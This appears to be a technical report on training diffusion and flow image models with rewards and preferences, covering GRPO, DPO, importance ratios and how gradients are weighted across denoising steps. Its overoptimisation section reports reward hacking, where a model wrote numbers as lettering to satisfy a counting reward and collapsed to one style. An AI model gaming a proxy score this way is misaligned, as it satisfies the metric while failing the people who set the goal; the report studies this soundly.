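# Weighting and discounting denoising steps when diffusion models are trained on preferences or rewards

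## How a diffusion model is trained from a score on the finished image

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images, and sometimes video, sound or molecules, by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Most systems that make pictures from written prompts use diffusion models or closely related flow models. Developers first train the network to imitate a large collection of captioned images. After this training, the model may still miscount objects, garble lettering, or produce pictures that people find dull. So developers add a second stage, often called alignment, in which they score the model's own images, or ask people which of two images they prefer, and adjust the network to make images like the better ones more likely.

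The network takes ten, twenty or fifty denoising steps to produce an image, but only the finished image is scored. The training objective has one term for each step, and weighting and discounting schemes set how much each term counts.

### Denoising in diffusion and flow models

To train a diffusion model, one takes a clean image $x_0$ (in practice usually a compressed representation of it), mixes in Gaussian noise of a chosen strength, and penalises the network for the squared error of its guess at that noise. Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise $x_T$, and at each step the network computes a mean $\mu_\theta$ for a slightly cleaner image, given the current image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. The sampler then draws the next image from a Gaussian around that mean:

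$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

The network controls the mean only. The noise schedule fixes the spread $\sigma_t$ in advance, at a different value for each step.

A flow model replaces the chain of random draws with a smooth path. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with pure noise $x_1$ along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$, where the flow time $t$ is the noise level. The network learns the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$ along that line. The sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and moves against the predicted velocity in steps of length $\Delta t$ until it reaches the finished image at $t=0$.

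In this report, early steps are the high-noise steps at the start of generation, and late steps are the low-noise steps at the end. Papers define the time variable $t$ differently. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, put noise at $t=0$ and data at $t=1$. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), on speech synthesis, likewise reverses the time order of the image method it builds on and has to rewrite the update rule to match. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) uses $t$ first for continuous time between 0 and 1 and then for a step index that counts down from $T$. The same discount $\gamma^t$ can therefore favour early steps in one paper and late steps in another.

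### Putting randomness into a flow model

In the deterministic sampler the starting noise is the only source of chance, as *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) points out. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trying variations and reinforcing those that score well, needs more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, give two reasons. Without noise along the way the model explores too little, and the probability of a step, which the training formulas require, becomes expensive to compute. Their remedy is a noisy sampler:

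$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Substituting the straight-line formula into $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ shows that this expression is the network's estimate of the original noise $x_1$. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) accordingly writes the noisy step as the deterministic step, minus a correction proportional to the estimated noise, plus a fresh Gaussian draw. The sampler removes a little more noise than the deterministic rule would and replaces it with new noise. A correction of exactly this size keeps the distribution of partly denoised images at each noise level the same as under the deterministic sampler.

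Given $x_t$, only $\epsilon$ in the formula is random, so the next image is a draw from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$. A flow model now has the same form as a diffusion model. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which is large in early steps and shrinks towards zero in late ones.

The noisy and deterministic samplers match exactly only in the limit of very short steps. Liu and colleagues could not tell noisy from deterministic samples by eye at 40 steps, but they saw colours drift and fine detail blur at 10 or 5. They still train on 10-step samples because the method only compares images with one another. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster with no loss of final reward. The reward improved slowly at a noise level $a$ of 0.1 and faster at values up to 0.7, but far too much noise ruined the images and brought the reward to zero.

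### Generation as a sequence of decisions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard way to model an agent that acts repeatedly. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c,t,x_t)$. The action is the next image, $x_{t-1}$. The policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. The reward is zero at every step but the last, where it equals the score $r(x_0,c)$ of the finished image.

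The gain is computational. Nobody can cheaply calculate the probability that a diffusion model produces a particular finished image, since countless noisy paths lead to it. The probability of one step is a Gaussian density, which is easy. The expected reward $J$ then has the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes one sampled step more likely, and the same final reward multiplies every term. This is correct on average because, over enough images, the steps that help are followed by higher rewards than the others. The estimate from any single image is noisy because a good step can occur in the same denoising path as bad ones.

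An alternative, reward-weighted regression, treats the whole image as one decision and repeats ordinary denoising training with larger weights on high-scoring images. Black and colleagues found that the step-by-step method did better than this on all three rewards they tested: small file size, large file size and predicted aesthetic quality.

The formula above allows only one update per batch, since its samples must come from the current parameters. To get several updates out of the same images, one multiplies each term by the importance ratio,

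$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

the probability of the sampled step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The correction becomes unreliable once the two models drift apart. Clipping, which Black and colleagues borrow from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the drift. Suppose an image scored well. Making its steps more likely improves the objective until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$; past that point the term is flat and its gradient is zero. For an image that scored badly the cut-off lies at $1-\varepsilon$. Black and colleagues drew 256 images per round, made four updates from them, and needed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, which they describe as very small by the standards of other reinforcement learning.

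### The group-relative advantage

A raw score means little without a comparison, since some prompts are easier than others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training, draws a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage:

$$A^i=\frac{r^i-\text{mean}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}{\text{std}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}.$$

Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Flow-GRPO brought this to flow models, as did a method published the same month by Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*. Apart from a penalty discussed below, both maximise

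$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_t^iA^i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A^i\big)\Big].$$

The advantage has no index $t$, so it is the same at every denoising step. If the best of the four images took ten steps to make, each step receives an advantage of 1.34. Xue and colleagues say they apply the reward to all timesteps because each image has only one.

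The two methods also differ in other ways. Xue and colleagues start all images for a prompt from the same noise, because training on video went wrong without this, and they update on a subset of the steps. Liu and colleagues use groups of 24 and add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's step probabilities have moved from the original model's. Xue and colleagues saw little difference with such a penalty and leave it out by default.

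Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

### Learning from pairs of images

The other route needs no numerical reward. People look at two images for the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into probabilities by supposing that each image has a hidden reward $r$ and that the preferred image $x^w$ beats the other, $x^l$, with probability

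$$P(x^w\succ x^l\mid c)=\text{sigmoid}\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big),$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give even odds.

One could fit a reward model to these choices and then run reinforcement learning on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Suppose the goal is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the pretrained one. The ideal model then has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each image by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the constant cancels when one image's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss on the model itself:

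$$-\log\,\text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\Big).$$

A diffusion model cannot give $p_\theta(x^w\mid c)$, as explained above, but it can give the probability of a whole generation path. The log-ratio between this probability and the reference model's is the sum of the log-ratios of the path's steps. Two methods make this practical, and they differ in where the noisy images come from.

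Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, keep the paths that the model actually followed. Training on a full path at once would take too much graphics memory. A path holds 20 to 50 noisy images at about 6 GB each, and they put the total at over 100 GB. Their method, D3PO, therefore applies the DPO loss to one step at a time, replacing the log-ratio of the image with the log-ratio of a single stored step. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) states the assumption behind this, which is that every step on the preferred image's path counts as better than the steps on the other path. Yang and colleagues number their steps upwards from pure noise, the reverse of the numbering used by Black and colleagues.

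Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, discards the paths and needs only the finished images. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, retrace the derivation. It starts from the loss on whole paths. Jensen's inequality then gives an upper bound in which one randomly chosen step stands in for the full sum, multiplied by the number of steps $T$. Finally, since nobody knows which path led to a given image, the method adds fresh noise to the finished image and treats the result as if the model had passed through it. In the notation of Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, each image then has an implicit reward at each noise level,

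$$r_t(x_0)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2,$$

which is positive when the model guesses the added noise $\epsilon$ better than the reference does. The loss pushes $r_t(x_0^w)$ above $r_t(x_0^l)$, with a factor for the noise level that earlier work mostly held constant. The price is that the re-noised images are stand-ins for the model's own intermediate states. In return the method can learn from any existing collection of judged pairs, such as the roughly 900,000 in the Pick-a-Pic v2 training set.

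### Overoptimisation

Any score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a model trained hard enough on it will exploit the imperfections. Black and colleagues rewarded their model when a vision-language model's description of an image matched a prompt that asked for a certain number of animals. The image model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One sample had the lettering "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. When they rewarded large file sizes, the pictures eventually turned into noise.

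The proxy score is the score used in training, and gold scores are separate measures of quality that are not used in training. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while gold scores fall. Black and colleagues saw this begin when they trained on ImageReward, a model of human preference, and checked the results with a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. For one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 reward queries.

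The two GRPO papers report scores from before and after training rather than such curves, but the gaps are wide. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval with or without the KL penalty, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When Xue and colleagues trained the flow model FLUX on HPS-v2.1, another model of human preference, its HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372 while its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Training on the same reward raised the older Stable Diffusion v1.4's GenEval score from 0.421 to 0.521, so the damage depends on the model as well as the reward.

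Gold scores can also fail to detect problems. When Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on scores from PickScore, a preference model, without the KL penalty, their image-quality measures held steady or improved. But the diffusion model had collapsed into a single style and produced nearly the same picture from every random start.

### One reward for every step

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, object to copying the final advantage to every step because this assumes that the better image had the better action at every step. They tested this assumption on 400 prompts, using a model that judges noisy intermediate images. Of the steps the model rated better, 37% belonged to the image with the lower final reward, and of the steps it rated worse, 44% belonged to the image with the higher final reward.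 Luo and colleagues describe this as roughly half, which overstates the figures, and they doubt that judges of noisy images are accurate. Such mismatches don't bias the policy gradient, which relies on averaging over many images, but they add a good deal of noise when there are only a couple of dozen images per prompt.

Giving every step the same reward misplaces credit, and it also does not ensure that every step has equal influence on training. Liu, He and Li (2026), in their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, complain that early steps, which settle the overall structure, and late steps, which refine detail, receive "identical gradient weights". That is true of the advantage and the factor $1/T$, but both multiply the gradient of the step's own log-probability, and nothing in the objective makes that gradient equally large for a noisy step and a nearly clean one.

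## Why log-ratios and gradients differ in size between noisy and clean steps

Since the advantage and the factor $1/T$ are the same at every step, any difference in size between the steps' terms must come from the step probabilities. These are Gaussian, so a few lines of algebra give the importance ratio and its gradient.

### The log-ratio of a single step

Take one denoising step from a given noisy image. The model that sampled it drew the next image $x$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate. After an update, the current model has a different mean, $\mu_\theta$, but the same $s$, which the noise schedule fixes. Write the sampled image as $x=\mu_{\text{old}}+s\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ standard Gaussian noise, and write $d=\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the shift in the mean. The two densities have the same normalising constant, which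 cancels, and what remains is

$$\log\rho=\frac{\|x-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2-\|x-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}=\frac{\|s\epsilon\|^2-\|s\epsilon-d\|^2}{2s^2}=\frac{d\cdot\epsilon}{s}-\frac{\|d\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

Only $\epsilon$ is random here. The first term is a weighted sum of independent standard Gaussians, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\|d\|^2/s^2$. The second term is a constant, equal to minus half that variance. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, who also build a training method on the quantity, call it the path variance:

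$$\lambda=\frac{\|d\|^2}{s^2},\qquad \log\rho\sim\mathcal N\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2},\ \lambda\Big).$$

So $\lambda$ alone determines both the mean and the spread of the log-ratio. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in the same way in *Flow-DPPO*, and note that $\lambda$ is twice the KL divergence between the two Gaussians.

If a Gaussian variable has mean $m$ and variance $v$, its exponential has mean $e^{m+v/2}$. The log-ratio has $m=-\lambda/2$ and $v=\lambda$, so the mean ratio is exactly 1. (This holds for any two distributions, because averaging the new density divided by the old, with samples from the old, integrates the new density.) The median ratio, however, is $e^{-\lambda/2}$, which is below 1 whenever the model has moved. With $\lambda=1$, the median is 0.61 and only 31% of sampled steps have a ratio above 1, but some of those ratios are large enough to bring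 the mean back up to 1. With $\lambda=0.01$, the median is 0.995 and 48% of sampled steps have a ratio above 1.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, observed the ratios of Flow-GRPO during training and found that their mean was below 1 and their spread differed greatly from step to step. They attribute the shift to the term $-\lambda/2$ and contrast this with language models, which use token probabilities instead of Gaussian ones. The contrast seems overstated, because for any two distributions, including those over tokens, the average log-ratio under the sampling model is minus a KL divergence and so is never positive. Gaussian steps only make its size easy to calculate. A negative average log-ratio also can't explain a mean ratio below 1, since the exact ratio has mean 1 no matter how negative the average log-ratio is.

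### What averaging over coordinates does to the ratio

The log-probability of a latent image is the sum of one term for each of its $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is many thousands. Wang, Priye and colleagues note that practical implementations of Flow-GRPO store the average of these terms instead of the sum. This divides the log-ratio by $D$, which is equivalent to replacing the ratio $\rho$ with its $D$-th root.

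Taking a root pulls large ratios down towards 1 by more than it pushes small ones up, so the roots of a quantity that averages 1 average less than 1. The formula gives the same result. Dividing a Gaussian variable by $D$ divides its mean by $D$ but its variance by $D^2$, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\rho^{1/D}\big]=\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2D}+\frac{\lambda}{2D^2}\Big).$$

The two terms in the exponent cancel only if $D=1$. For a realistic $D$ the second is negligible, and the average ratio is below 1 by about $\lambda/2D$. Averaging leaves each sample's ratio on the same side of 1, because taking a root never moves a ratio across 1, but it squeezes all the ratios into a very narrow band. This largely explains why clipping ranges in this field are so small. Wang, Liang and colleagues, for example, use a range of 0.0001 for Flow-GRPO.

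Wang, Priye and colleagues checked the law on a very small debugging version of Stable Diffusion 3. They trained it with eight denoising steps and a reward for images that compress well, and averaged the statistics over the last 50 updates of each of three runs. At the final step, they computed $\lambda/D$ directly from the means of the two models and got 0.0054. For this value, the law predicts an average log-ratio, or drift, of −0.0027, and the measured drift was also −0.0027. They repeated the runs with a rule that clips log-ratios on a scale set by $\lambda$. This cut $\lambda/D$ to 0.0001 and the drift to −0.00004, and hardly changed the reward.

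The variance of the averaged log-ratio agreed less well with the prediction. The measured value was $7.3\times10^{-7}$, more than twice the predicted $3.3\times10^{-7}$. Some excess is expected, because the law holds for a given noisy image and $\lambda$ varies between images. Mixing images in a batch adds a quarter of the variance of $\lambda/D$. The law is a theorem about Gaussians with equal variance, so the audit tests whether a working implementation meets the theorem's conditions. The implementation seems to meet them, at least in a toy model.

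The audit's figures also allow a rougher estimate of the full, unaveraged $\lambda$. Dividing $\lambda/D$ by $\lambda/D^2$ gives a $D$ of about 16,400, and so a $\lambda$ of about 89. An exact importance ratio would then have a median of about $e^{-44}$, and no batch of practical size would contain the rare huge ratios that make its mean equal 1. The code instead reported a median ratio of 0.997. The code's ratio is useful for clipping, and its gradient points the same way as the exact log-ratio's, but it no longer corrects for the difference between the two models.

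### The native weight of a flow sampler

So far $\lambda$ depends on how far the mean of the next image moves. The network of a flow model does not output this mean, however. It outputs a velocity, and the sampler's formula turns the velocity into a mean. In Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler the velocity enters that formula twice, once on its own and once inside the estimate of the original noise. If training changes the velocity by $\delta v=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$, the mean therefore moves by

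$$d=-\Big(1+\frac{(1-t)\sigma_t^2}{2t}\Big)\Delta t\,\delta v.$$

The standard deviation of the step is $s=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$. Dividing the shift by it gives a factor that depends only on the sampler, which Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO*, call the native weight:

$$w(t)=\frac{\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\sigma_t}\Big(1+\frac{(1-t)\sigma_t^2}{2t}\Big),\qquad \log\rho=-w(t)\,\delta v\cdot\epsilon-\tfrac12 w(t)^2\|\delta v\|^2.$$

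It follows that $\lambda=w(t)^2\|\delta v\|^2$. The same factor scales the gradient. Just after sampling, the two models are still identical and $\delta v=0$, so the squared term contributes nothing and

$$\nabla_\theta\log\rho=-w(t)\,\epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta.$$

$w(t)$ combines two effects. The probabilities of a Gaussian's samples are more sensitive to the position of the mean when the Gaussian is narrow, in proportion to $1/s$. A given change in velocity moves the mean in proportion to $\Delta t$, so a short step moves it less. Multiplying these factors gives $\Delta t/(\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t})$, which is the $\sqrt{\Delta t}/\sigma_t$ at the front of the formula. The bracket accounts for the second appearance of the velocity.

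The sources disagree about the sign inside the bracket. Lee and Ye, Ping and colleagues, and He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, use a plus. Wang, Priye and colleagues use a minus in an appendix, but that sign applies to a process running from image to noise. Generation runs from noise to image, so it takes the plus. The audit by Wang, Priye and colleagues does not depend on this formula, because it compares the means directly.

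With Flow-GRPO's schedule, $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the bracket becomes the constant $1+a^2/2$, and as He and colleagues show, the weight reduces to

$$w(t)=\Big(\frac1a+\frac a2\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}.$$

A step's weight tends to zero at pure noise and grows without limit towards the finished image. At pure noise, the schedule makes $\sigma_t$ infinite, so the official code has to substitute a finite value. For $\lambda$, Wang, Priye and colleagues conclude that path variance diverges near $t=0$ unless the velocity change shrinks fast enough there. The noise strength $a$ scales the weights of all steps by the same factor.

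DanceGRPO keeps $\sigma_t$ at a constant $\eta$, so its weight is $\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\big(1/\eta+\eta(1-t)/2t\big)$. If $\eta$ is small, the second term stays small for most of the path.

### The native weight of the DDIM sampler

Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 predict noise instead of velocity, and policy-gradient training usually samples from them with DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a sampler whose injected noise $\sigma_t$ is adjustable. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the share of a noisy image's variance that comes from the clean image, rising from near 0 at pure noise to 1 at the end, and let $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. With $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ for the predicted noise, the mean of a DDIM step is

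$$\mu_\theta=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon_\theta.$$

The first term removes all the predicted noise, and the second puts back the amount that belongs at the next, lower noise level, less what the fresh random draw will supply. Collecting the two coefficients of $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ shows how far a change $\delta\hat\epsilon$ in the prediction moves the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ then gives the native weight:

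$$w(t)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}-\sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right).$$

The log-ratio then has the same form as for flow models, with $\delta\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\delta v$. Lee and Ye plot this weight for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and say it spans orders of magnitude.

The formula becomes easier to read at the setting of $\sigma_t$ that makes DDIM behave like the original diffusion sampler. Let $\text{SNR}_t=\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of the partly denoised image. Substituting that $\sigma_t$ and simplifying gives

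$$w(t)^2=\frac{\text{SNR}_{t-1}}{\text{SNR}_t}-1.$$

A step's native weight is therefore large when the step multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by a large factor, regardless of the reward or what the picture shows. A mid-generation step that raises $\bar\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the ratio from 1 to 1.5 and has a weight of 0.71. A late step that raises $\bar\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the ratio from 9 to 99 and has a weight of 3.2.

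### Ten equal steps

Suppose a flow sampler goes from $t=1$ to $t=0$ in ten steps of 0.1. The table compares Flow-GRPO's noise schedule at its usual strength, $a=0.7$, with DanceGRPO's constant noise of 0.3. The $\lambda$ values are for the case where training has changed the velocity by the same amount at every step, and are scaled to equal 1 at $t=0.9$.

| Flow time $t$ | $w$, Flow-GRPO | $\lambda$, Flow-GRPO | $w$, DanceGRPO | $\lambda$, DanceGRPO |
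|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 3.9 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 9 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 21 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 81 | 1.48 | 1.95 |

In Flow-GRPO, the weight grows ninefold from $t=0.9$ to $t=0.1$, and $\lambda$, which is proportional to the square of the weight, grows 81-fold. In DanceGRPO, the weight grows only about 1.4-fold. The difference is entirely due to the noise schedule. Flow-GRPO's $\sigma_t$ falls from 2.1 to 0.23 between these two steps, so the same shift of the mean is much larger relative to the noise.

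The figure of 81 depends heavily on the assumption that the velocity changes equally at both steps. A velocity change $\delta v$ alters the network's estimate of the original noise by $(1-t)\,\delta v$. If the noise estimate changed equally instead, the velocity change would be nine times larger at $t=0.9$ than at $t=0.1$, and $\lambda$ would be the same at both steps. The native weight describes only the sampler's effect, and no formula can determine how training changes the network at different noise levels.

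Real samplers also take unequal steps. High-resolution models commonly use timestep shifting, which makes the early steps short and the late ones long. Lee and Ye observe that, with constant noise, $w$ then follows roughly the square root of the step length, so a step four times as long has only about twice the weight. They consider this too little and argue that credit should be proportional to step length. With Flow-GRPO's schedule, shifting widens the range of weights further. A typical setting moves an evenly spaced $t$ to $3t/(1+2t)$. Of ten such steps, the second starts at $t=0.96$ with a weight of 0.07 and the last starts at $t=0.25$ with a weight of 1.54. This is a 22-fold range, or about 12-fold without the last step.

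Another sampler, coefficients-preserving sampling, adds noise in proportion to the noise level at which the step arrives. The closed form in Ping and colleagues shows that the weights still differ between steps. With steps of 0.1, the weight at $t=0.2$ is eight times the weight at $t=0.9$ for any setting of the noise strength, and the last step has no noise and hence no ratio. Ping and colleagues add that earlier work with this sampler leaves out the division by $2s^2$ for numerical stability. This multiplies each step's gradient by $2s^2$ and reverses the order, so that the gradient at $t=0.9$ becomes eight times the one at $t=0.2$.

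### Measured gradients

Wang, Liang and colleagues measured Flow-GRPO's gradients separately at each denoising step. The largest was roughly 20 times the smallest, and gradient size rose steadily as the noise level fell, closely following the sampler's scale factor. On a shifted grid, the native weight should also vary by a factor of about 20, so the sampler's formula appears to account for most of the difference in gradient size, without any large systematic change in how sensitive the network's velocity is to its parameters.

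Wang, Liang and colleagues conclude from this that late steps make the model overfit particular noise levels. The formula leads He and colleagues to a similar conclusion, that late refinement steps dominate the optimisation although they have little effect on the content of the image. Both conclusions assume that the size of a gradient measures its effect on training. But a gradient computed from sampled images has one part that remains after averaging and another that averages out, and the native weight scales the two differently.

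### Signal and scatter

Consider how the final reward depends on the noise drawn at the various steps. Number the steps $k$, let $s_k$ be the standard deviation of the noise at step $k$, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of the final reward with respect to the image that step $k$ produces, with the rest of generation held fixed. The length of $g_k$ measures step influence. For small noise, a first-order expansion gives

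$$R\approx R_0+\sum_j s_j\,\epsilon_j\cdot g_j.$$

With $S$ for the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the advantage is then

$$A\approx\frac1S\sum_j s_j\,\epsilon_j\cdot g_j.$$

If the images of a group start from different noise, $S$ also includes the variation that this causes. Every step receives this same $A$, so step $k$ contributes the term $-w(t_k)\,A\,\epsilon_k\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta$ to the gradient. Average it over the noise. The draws at different steps are independent, so every part of $A$ that stems from another step averages to zero against $\epsilon_k$. Only the step's own part survives:

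$$\mathbb E[A\,\epsilon_k]=\frac{s_k\,g_k}{S}.$$

Multiplying by $w(t_k)$, and recalling that $s_k=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, gives the expected gradient

$$-\Big(1+\frac{(1-t)\sigma_t^2}{2t}\Big)\frac{\Delta t}{S}\;g_k\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta.$$

The $1/\sigma_t$ in the native weight has cancelled. The bracket is the same at every step with Flow-GRPO's schedule, and it varies by a factor of 1.4 over the ten steps above with DanceGRPO's. This leaves the step length and the step influence. The linear expansion is not essential, because integration by parts gives the same result for any smooth reward, with $g_k$ averaged over the noise. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a matching expression for continuous time, in which the leading part of the objective is the integral over flow time of the velocity change times the gradient of the expected advantage.

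$A$ and each coordinate of $\epsilon_k$ have a variance of 1 at every step by construction, so a sampled term is about $w(t_k)$ times as large as the network's own gradient, however little the step matters for the reward. In the ten-step example with Flow-GRPO's schedule, two steps of equal influence at $t=0.9$ and $t=0.1$ have equal expected gradients, but the samples at $t=0.1$ scatter nine times as widely.

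Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, define the noise-to-signal ratio as the variance of a gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. This ratio is 81 times higher for the late step, so it takes 81 times as many images to estimate that step's gradient with the same relative precision. The ratio is higher because the late step injects a ninth as much noise and so causes only a small part of the differences in reward within the group. Nearly all of the shared advantage is due to other steps. If early steps also have more influence on the final image, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* argues, the gap is even wider.

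Starting noise also adds to the scatter because it changes the reward, but no term in the objective lets the model learn from it. DanceGRPO removes this source of scatter by sharing the starting noise across samples.

The result changes if the steps do not share an advantage. He et al. generate images with noise at only one chosen step and compare those images. The standard deviation of the rewards then comes from that step alone and equals $s_k\|g_k\|$. Dividing by it gives $\mathbb E[A\,\epsilon_k]=g_k/\|g_k\|$, which has length 1 at every step. Even tiny reward differences at a late step are scaled up to the same size as those at other steps, so the expected gradient is proportional to $w(t)$. The claim that late steps dominate the optimisation holds for this design, but not for ordinary Flow-GRPO, where they dominate the scatter.

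### What an added weight changes

Lee and Ye regard the native weight as an artefact of the sampler's mathematics, which distributes credit by the noise schedule instead of by importance. That is a fair description for single samples, but on average the unweighted terms already credit each step for its own contribution. *DIA (2026)*, which studies diffusion models that choose actions, shows this by rewriting the policy gradient. The original gradient uses one shared return for all denoising steps. The rewritten one has the same expectation but gives each step its own advantage, which is the change in expected return that the step causes.

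The unweighted sum thus estimates the true gradient of the expected reward, up to a division by $S$ that is the same for all steps of an image, as long as the model being updated is the one that sampled the images. Averaging log-probabilities over coordinates also leaves the relative weights of the steps unchanged, since it divides every step's gradient by the same $D$. After the first update from a batch, clipping and the imperfect importance ratio introduce errors.

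Multiplying the terms by unequal weights changes the expected update. One network serves all steps, so where a change that helps early steps hurts late ones, the weights determine which steps the update favors. If each step had its own parameters, a positive weight would only change that step's learning rate. For someone who still wants the highest expected reward, unequal weights therefore introduce a bias, but they may lower the variance. Suppose two steps have equal true gradients of size 1, pointing the same way, with independent scatter of 1 and 9. Their unweighted sum has a signal of 2 and a scatter of about 9.1. A weight of 1/9 on the second step lowers the signal to 1.1 but the scatter to 1.4, which raises the signal-to-scatter ratio from 0.22 to 0.79. This can be worthwhile with a few dozen images per prompt, but with very many images the scatter averages out and only the bias is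 left.

The trade-off may also change during training. In the control problems that Han and Yang analysed, the noise-to-signal ratio typically rose as the policy approached an optimum, in some cases without bound. Apart from variance, a developer may choose weights because an objective other than the expected proxy score may produce better images.

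## How much each step affects the final image, and how this is measured

Step influence, the length of $g_k$ in the notation above, is how much altering one denoising step changes the final reward when the rest of generation is held fixed. It depends on the prompt, on what the network does in the remaining steps, and on what the reward model can detect, whereas the native weight depends only on the sampler's formula. Step influence also differs from gradient size, because a step that hardly affects the reward can still have a large sampled gradient.

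### Noise at a single step

He et al. measured the effect of each step separately. They generated images with the deterministic sampler, switched to Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler for one step, and then finished deterministically. Images that branch from the same point differ only in the noise drawn there, so any difference between their rewards must come from that step. For each step, they generated groups of 24 images for 200 prompts, scored them with PickScore, and took the standard deviation of the scores. The standard deviation was highest when the noise was added in steps 0 to 2 and close to zero when it was added in steps 6 to 8. They conclude that early interventions have the most impact and base their loss weights on this.

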